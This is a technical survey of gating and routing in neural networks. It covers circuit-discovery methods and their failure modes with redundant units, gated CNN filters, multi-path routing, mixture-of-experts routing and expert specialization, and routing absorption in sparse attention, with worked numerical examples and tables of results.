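A search can miss some units partly because of how the units combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways units can combine, called AND, OR and ADDER gates. These are unrelated to the gates that multiply a unit's output.

In their small example, two units each output 1, and a third receives the sum $x$. The third unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR. For addition, the second unit outputs 1.5 and the third passes on the sum.

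| Combination | Both on | One on | Both off | Found by removing one | Found by restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Both |
| Addition | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both | Both |

Most searches start from the full network and remove units or connections. In the OR case, their results depend on the method:

- ACDC deletes whichever connection it tests first, because the output doesn't change. The other then becomes essential and stays.
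- Edge Pruning keeps one to preserve the output and drops the other to reduce the penalty. The starting values of the gates determine which one survives.
- EAP, which uses a single gradient, finds neither. With both units on, $x$ is 2, where the slope of the OR function is zero.

Integrated gradients would give each unit a score of 0.5 both here and in the AND case, so the scores wouldn't show whether both units are needed or either can replace the other.

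A smaller circuit isn't a better guide to which units matter when either of two units can produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. A alone, B alone and both together each reproduce the output perfectly, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Forcing B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the full network's output to 1, while a circuit with only A still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the full network under every such intervention, although A and B never differ when the network runs normally.

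Chen, Yang and colleagues combine removal with restoration, which starts from a changed input and puts back original values one at a time. They classify a connection as part of an AND if only removal finds it, part of an OR if only restoration finds it, and part of a sum if both do. In GPT-2 small, the OR connections into a component usually came from attention heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

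The combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, and removing them did more damage. They also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the names task, combining the tests reduced the average number of differences between two Edge Pruning circuits by about 90. Some of that reduction may be because the combined version of Edge Pruning averages two separately trained masks.

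Some cases fit none of the three categories. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that behave as if any two of them were enough. Removing one has almost no effect, and after all three are removed, restoring one raises accuracy from 31.2 percent to at most 31.6 percent. Testing by removing or restoring one connection at a time would therefore miss all three.

Neurons whose effects simply add up can also look redundant if the test only checks whether the answer changes. Yavuz gave language models questions that require an intermediate step, such as a Lion King riddle where the model must identify Simba to answer "Scar". Replacing the values of 12 neurons with those from a question about the main character usually changed the answer to the intermediate one, "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. For the Lion King riddle, four neurons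 were enough to change the answer in one model and eight in another.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. Yet the neurons' effects were close to additive. For example, if four neurons each lower the model's preference for the right answer by 2, any two are enough to overcome a preference of 3, so there are two separate pairs that work. A preference of 7 requires all four. This fits Yavuz's finding that separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a preference below 4, but in only 4 of 13 above it. However, Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

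Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from the criterion for accepting gates. Distillation Guided Routing accepts any gates that leave the top class unchanged. It should have more equally acceptable solutions for images that the network classifies confidently, because the network can lose more units before the class changes. In Yavuz's experiments the aim was to change the answer, so there were fewer ways to do so when the model was confident.

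### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

If many circuits work, researchers must choose among them, and they usually prefer the most faithful. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this choice on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence from the full model's probabilities on one set of prompts. Then they checked how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for one task, a correct answer. In both measurements, connections outside the circuit took their values from other prompts.

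For circuits found by four search methods in pretrained language models, the more faithful circuit in a pair did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In these pairs, it did worse by only about one or two percentage points on average. When faithfulness was measured with values outside the circuit set to zero, the rate rose to between 37.6 and 44.1 percent, and the average gap for a method that learns masks reached 11.75 points.

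Some of these reversals occur because a circuit can match the full model's probabilities more closely than another circuit does and still give a different answer from the full model. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A circuit with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.31 and gives the same answer as the full model. A circuit with 0.49 and 0.51 gives the other answer, though its KL divergence is only 0.02. Chance may also account for some of the small losses, since each test used 100 prompts.

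Geng and colleagues also attribute many reversals to the effect of replacing the values outside a circuit. This changes the inputs to the circuit's remaining units, much as removing one neuron can activate another that was dead. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement values, even if another matches the model better on new prompts. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits whose faithfulness scores ranked them wrongly on both sets of prompts, and restored the original values of some outside connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the connections and on new ones.

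In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside connections was enough to correct the ranking. This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the wrong rankings. But the search tried up to 50 combinations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

### What soft gates ease and what they hide

Soft gates have an advantage with two OR units because they can keep both visible. Under an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.05, gates that start at 1 would both fall to 0.475, while a mask with an L0 penalty would keep just one unit. But one can't tell from these values that either unit alone would be enough, and a cut-off of 0.5 would turn both off and reduce the output to 0.

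An AND combination can also mislead if gates can exceed 1. In the small example above, the output depends only on the sum of the two gated units, so amplifying one can make up for removing the other, just as with two units that simply add up. The search can then miss a unit that the original network needs.

Causal Head Gating fits gates under opposite pressures, which helps to separate needed units from harmless ones. This advantage comes from comparing two fits, so a researcher could also get it with binary masks. Binary masks may even be clearer when there are many fits, because the average of a unit's mask is the share of runs that selected it. An average soft gate of 0.5 could mean that the unit was at half strength in every run or fully on in half of them.

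Neither soft nor hard gates show which connections a task uses if they act on whole units. A gate of 1 on an attention head preserves all the head's outgoing connections, including those that the task doesn't use. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much these extra connections can raise accuracy. The core shared by all their groups of words had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model, with only its selected connections on, and 0.51 to 0.99 with every connection from the same components on. A set of heads can therefore look almost complete without showing which of many possible circuits through those heads the network uses.

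Choosing gates by faithfulness is also risky for both soft and hard gates, and a better optimizer would only more reliably find the solution that scores best on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues compared binary circuits, so their error rates may not apply to soft gates, which also change the strength of the units that stay on.

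## Gates that route computation in the running model

When a hard gate built into a model is 0, its unit doesn't run. Later layers learned in training to work without that unit, and there is no fuller version of the network to match. Built-in gates therefore avoid three choices that researchers have to make when they fit gates to a finished network: what replaces a unit that is off, where to round, and how closely the result should match the full network.

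A routing gate helps cause the output by design, whereas a fitted gate is an estimate that may be wrong. A record of the routing gates shows for certain which units took part in an answer, but not how much each contributed, whether other units could have done the same job, or what in the input opened the gate.

### Filters selected for each image

Li and colleagues, who used binary gates to detect altered images, built those gates into trained image classifiers and then retrained the networks. A small module in each convolutional layer, except the first and last, selects the layer's filters before they run:

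1. Average each incoming channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Pass these numbers through two small layers of neurons to get one score per filter.
3. Run the filters with positive scores and skip the rest.

The third step has no slope, so training works differently. It adds random noise to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The gate is then hard for a random half of the training images and soft for the other half, where the noisy score passes through the same stretched sigmoid as in the hard concrete gate. The backward pass always uses the slope of the soft version, so the hard half amounts to a straight-through estimator. The noise favors clear decisions, because a filter with a score of 0.5 gets a hard gate of 1 only 69 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for a score of 3.

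Three losses shape the gates. The first penalizes their sum to make them sparse. The second pushes each layer's gates and its filters' average outputs toward the same pattern, so that a filter responds mainly to images that switch it on. The third rewards gates from which a simple classifier attached to each layer can predict the image's class.

After training, some filters run for every image, some never run, and the rest run only for some images. In VGG-16, the share of input-dependent filters grew with depth. Even so, 60 filters in the last convolutional layer ran for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Li and colleagues suggest that these filters each encode several concepts because the network isn't wide enough to give every concept its own filter.

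They also trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the losses:

| Additional losses | Accuracy (%) | Input-dependent filters (%) | Never on (%) | Always on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.17 | 0.30 | 13.25 | 86.45 |
| Sparsity | 92.94 | 0.24 | 59.60 | 40.16 |
| Sparsity, output matching | 92.81 | 0.00 | 15.22 | 84.78 |
| Sparsity, class information | 92.99 | 29.00 | 32.55 | 38.45 |
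| All three | 93.08 | 30.27 | 35.24 | 34.49 |

With only the sparsity penalty, the modules almost never selected different filters for different images. They permanently switched off 60 percent of the filters, which is ordinary pruning. Adding the class-information loss raised the share of filters whose selection depended on the input from 0.24 percent to 29 percent. Li and colleagues therefore trained the link between gates and classes into the network, so the link is weak evidence that the original network used separate filters for separate classes.

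The depth at which the gates diverge is more informative, because the class loss applies in every gated layer. In VGG-16, images of animals and of man-made objects had similar gates until the seventh convolutional layer, and images of different dog breeds had similar gates until the ninth. Separate filters were evidently of little use in the early layers, even though the loss rewarded them.

To test whether the filters became easier to interpret, Li and colleagues used a dataset with labeled regions for 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colors. A filter matches a concept in an image if the overlap between the labeled region and the area where the filter responds strongly is more than 1 percent of their combined area. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best concept. The table gives average scores at four depths, along with ImageNet accuracy.

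| Network | Accuracy (%) | Early | Lower middle | Upper middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original | 71.59 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| VGG-16, gated | 71.51 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-18, original | 69.76 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-18, gated | 67.62 | 0.106 | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.062 |

Scores rose at every depth, while accuracy fell by 0.08 points for VGG-16 and 2.14 points for ResNet-18. But 1 percent is a lenient standard for a match. The output-matching loss also directly discourages filters from responding to many kinds of image, so the gain may come more from that loss than from the gates.

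Hard gates make it easy to test which filters switch off when part of an image is covered. When researchers covered a car's wheels with black blocks, three filters in VGG-16's twelfth convolutional layer that had each responded to a different part of the wheel switched off. One of the three also switched off when the researchers covered bicycle and motorcycle wheels. In ResNet-18, the combined area of the filters that switched off matched the covered feature about three times as well as the best single filter did, except in the lowest layers. This supports looking for sets of units instead of interpreting each one alone.

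### Soft connections between parallel paths

The network in *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* has soft gates and never switches anything off. Each path computes one score for every path in the next stage, and a softmax turns the scores into gates $g_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The input to path $j$ of the next stage is

$$Y_j = \sum_i g_{ij}\,X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the output of path $i$. Suppose two paths output 4 and 10, the first with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second with gates of 0.3 and 0.7. The next stage then receives 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.6 on one path and 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.4 on the other.

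These gates learned only from the classification loss, yet their values came to depend on the image. In a two-path network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, one early gate was largest for mostly blue images. Later gates responded to birds, to the patterns on snakes' bodies, and to animals with a raised upper body. An image of a hummingbird against the sky therefore had an early gate value similar to that of an electric ray in water, but a later gate value similar to that of another hummingbird on a green background.

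Making the gates depend on the image also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a two-path network had an error rate of 7.03 percent with these gates, compared with 7.89 percent with learned connections that were the same for every image.

These gates varied with the image without the special loss that the hard gates needed. One likely reason is that a hard gate changes only if its score crosses a threshold. If a different image moves a soft gate from 0.55 to 0.65, the gate's value has changed with the input, but a hard gate would round both values to 1. The networks also differ in that the multi-path network has gates from the start of training, while Li and colleagues added theirs to a trained network.

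The disadvantage of soft gates is that every path contributes to every answer. In the numerical example, through a gate of only 0.3, the second path supplies 3 of the 6.6 units that reach the first path of the next stage, or nearly half. A path's contribution is the gate multiplied by the signal it scales.

### Mixture of experts: a hard choice with soft weights

Built-in gates are now standard in large language models. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that the top ten models with disclosed architectures in a public ranking all used a mixture of experts. This design replaces a single MLP block with many separate ones, called experts. A router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. The open model gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

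The layer's output is a weighted sum over the set $T$ of chosen experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for the token's internal state $x$. In this small example, two of four experts run, and each output is a single number:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | 8 | 2.15 |
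| C | 0 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | not computed | 0 |

The weights come from a softmax over the two chosen scores, and the layer's output is 2.88. Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before choosing, which would give A and B weights of 0.64 and 0.24.

The choice is hard, so a tiny change in a score can have a large effect on the layer's output. If C's score rose from 0.99 to 1.01, C would replace B. If C's output were −5, the layer's output would then fall from 2.88 to −0.63.

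The weights are soft, but a large weight doesn't imply a large contribution. B supplies three quarters of the output despite having the smaller weight. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) therefore measure an expert's activity by its weight times the size of its output in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They point out that a selected expert may output almost nothing.

The router doesn't necessarily select the best available expert. Training evaluates only the route that the model takes. A separate loss usually keeps all experts about equally busy, but it depends only on each expert's total use. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the chosen routes with others that need the same amount of computation. For tokens that the model predicts confidently, the router's preferences agreed well with how useful the routes were. For the uncertain tokens on which hard reasoning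 depends, all four models they tested consistently had better routes that the router didn't choose. Retraining only the final layer's router changed how often two of the models solved competition mathematics problems.

### What expert choices reveal about meaning

One test is whether a word with two meanings goes to different experts depending on its meaning. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses pairs of sentences in which a word has either the same sense or different senses. The same-sense pairs show how much routing changes for other reasons. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example without that control. The word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" shared only 14 percent of its experts in the first routing step, and the shared experts mostly dealt with grammar.

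*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the choice of experts by the similarity of tokens' internal states. The router only multiplies a token's state by a matrix, so tokens with similar states must get similar scores, though tokens with very different states can too. Context changes a token's state, and the choice of experts changes with it. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

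Two of their experiments show that inferring a text's topic from the experts it activates can be misleading. In the first, they compared various reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80 percent of the processing. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60 percent of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Which model wrote the solution therefore affected expert use about as much as which problem it solved.

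In the second, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost identical experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts about four topics, but the missing experts mattered a great deal once the text included the model's answers. The researchers suspect that these layers are already preparing the start of the answer, which looks much the same for every prompt.

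Researchers also disagree about whether a single expert specializes in one task. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are narrow specialists, such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They showed a language model the passages in which an expert contributed most strongly and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model used the description to pick out passages where the expert was active. For most experts, these picks had an F1 score above 0.8, which combines the share of active passages the model found with the share of its picks that were right.

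Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of rarely active features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and counted how many of about 50 topics those features covered. The average was 11.3 topics per expert in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices.

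A random set of 20 features would cover about 16.6 topics, so the experts are somewhat more coherent than chance. Lasy and colleagues expect a true specialist to cover only one topic. That is too strict, since a broad field such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 topics, but 11 is still a lot for one specialty. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere.

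The two groups' scores differ largely because their tests do. Herbst and colleagues used strongly active passages as positives and made them half of the test, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues drew positives from all the passages the router sent to an expert and made them only 15 percent of the test, so always answering "active" would score 0.26. On that second test, descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions that covered many features scored 0.49 and 0.60. An expert may well be most active when performing one function but also perform many others. A short label would then describe its strongest contributions fairly well but explain poorly why the router selects it.

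### From single experts to paths

Even if a single expert serves many functions, the sequence of experts across layers may still be specific. This sequence is again a routing path, but here it is part of the computation.

Ye and colleagues begin by working out what the router can respond to. They split a token's internal state $h$ into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

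$R$ is the router's matrix, with one row per expert. The second part has no effect on the scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the state has 2,880 dimensions and $R$ has 32 rows, so at least 2,848 dimensions cannot affect the choice of experts in that layer.

In six models, information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the part of the input that the router ignores, especially in the middle layers. Yet a simple classifier could use the ignored part to predict the layer's top expert about 67 percent of the time. The ignored part can't have caused that choice, so the two must be correlated for other reasons. A feature can therefore predict which expert runs even if the router doesn't use it.

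The researchers then recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths tended to have related meanings, even across languages. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in times of day. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also finds paths that specialize, without supervision, in punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time.

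However, a path is more likely to look coherent than a single expert because it collects far fewer tokens. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so the tokens are spread thinly among them. Ye and colleagues provide a better test by separately clustering the part of the state that the router uses and the part it ignores. At least 95 percent of the clusters were interpretable in both cases. But ten tokens from a cluster based on the ignored part were nearly always the same token repeated, with 1.1 distinct tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the part the router uses. The paths therefore seem to group different words by function.

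### Whether the router needs to learn

Even when a path has a clear meaning, many others might have worked equally well. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested this by training small language models with different routers. Most of these routers give each expert a vector and choose the experts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the token's. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

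| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard learned router | 32.76 |
| Learned vectors, about as many routing parameters | 33.14 |
| Learned vectors, 81 percent fewer routing parameters | 33.93 |
| Random vectors, never trained | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position | 36.04 |

Learned routing helps, but the model without any is only 10 percent worse than the best one. The experts must have adapted to whichever tokens they received. The two untrained routers had only one run each, though the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs of the other models.

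*Self-Routing* (2026) reports a larger gap between random and learned routing, with random routing doing substantially worse in a model based on GPT-2. But a model that took its routing scores directly from the token's internal state, with no separate router to train, did about as well as one with a learned router. Routing apparently has to depend on the content, but the rest of the network can learn to produce suitable scores.

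What each expert does also changes from one training run to the next. Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the 20 words that each expert promoted most, then looked for the most similar expert in a second run. The best matches shared 13 to 15 percent of their combined words. The best of 1,024 random lists would share nearly 3 percent, so the agreement is about five times chance. They report 500 times chance because they compare against a single random pair. The experts' weights were no more alike across runs than chance would predict. Some roles therefore recur, but which expert has which role depends largely on chance during training.

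### Routing absorption

Aquino-Michaels (2026) measured this kind of adaptation more directly in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*. The gates act on attention, with one gate for each pairing of a token with a position it can draw information from. They are meant to keep only the 64 most useful of 512 positions for each token. The gates have 393,000 parameters, in a small language model with 31 million.

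Soft gates trained together with the model gave a perplexity of 48.73, only 2.2 percent lower than the 49.83 from random gates that were never trained. After training, replacing the learned gate scores with random noise made little difference, and the gates were barely better than chance at predicting which positions received the most attention.

The hard gates never learned anything because the code kept the top 64 scores and passed no gradient back to them. Perplexity was therefore almost the same with these gates (71.22) as with random ones (71.24). A straight-through estimator would have supplied a gradient, so this comparison is not evidence against hard gates in general.

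A soft gate becomes uninformative when the weights adapt to it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the output should be 6. If the weight is frozen, only a gate of 1 works, and a gate of 0.25 gives 1.5. If the weight can change, a gate of 0.25 also works once the weight has grown to 8. The gate's value then reflects where training started, not how much the unit matters. Experts can adapt similarly, because an expert that keeps receiving certain tokens learns to process them, even if the router chose it at random.

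As expected, freezing the model makes the gates informative again. When Aquino-Michaels trained only the gates on a finished model, perplexity fell from 46.86 with random gates to 37.29, about the same as the model's perplexity without gates. More than 99 percent of the improvement came in the first 500 steps. Training the same gates alongside the model for 50,000 steps had achieved little.

A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, allowed a test of the cases in between. All 28 layers had gates, but the attention weights could change in only some of them:

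| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

The random gates became less harmful as more layers adapted, because the model compensated for them, while the learned gates didn't get worse. This is the best evidence for routing absorption, although it comes from 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and the remaining difference between learned and random gates is large. Aquino-Michaels proposes that the model can compensate for the gates because it has about 80 times as many parameters as they do, but no experiment varied that ratio during joint training.

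Adaptation can also make rounding much more harmful. Aquino-Michaels froze two models, one trained normally and one trained with soft gates, and fitted new gates to predict each model's 64 most important positions. The predictions were similarly accurate, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.80. With a hard mask that kept only the predicted positions, the normally trained model had a perplexity of 48.6 and the soft-gated model had a perplexity of 601.6. The soft-gated model had learned to work with every position partly on, so keeping only 64 positions removed information it relied on, even when those positions were well chosen.

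Training with a new random mask at every step didn't prevent the dependence. The resulting model had a perplexity of 78.2 with no mask, about twice that of the normally trained model, and 104.4 with a fixed random mask.
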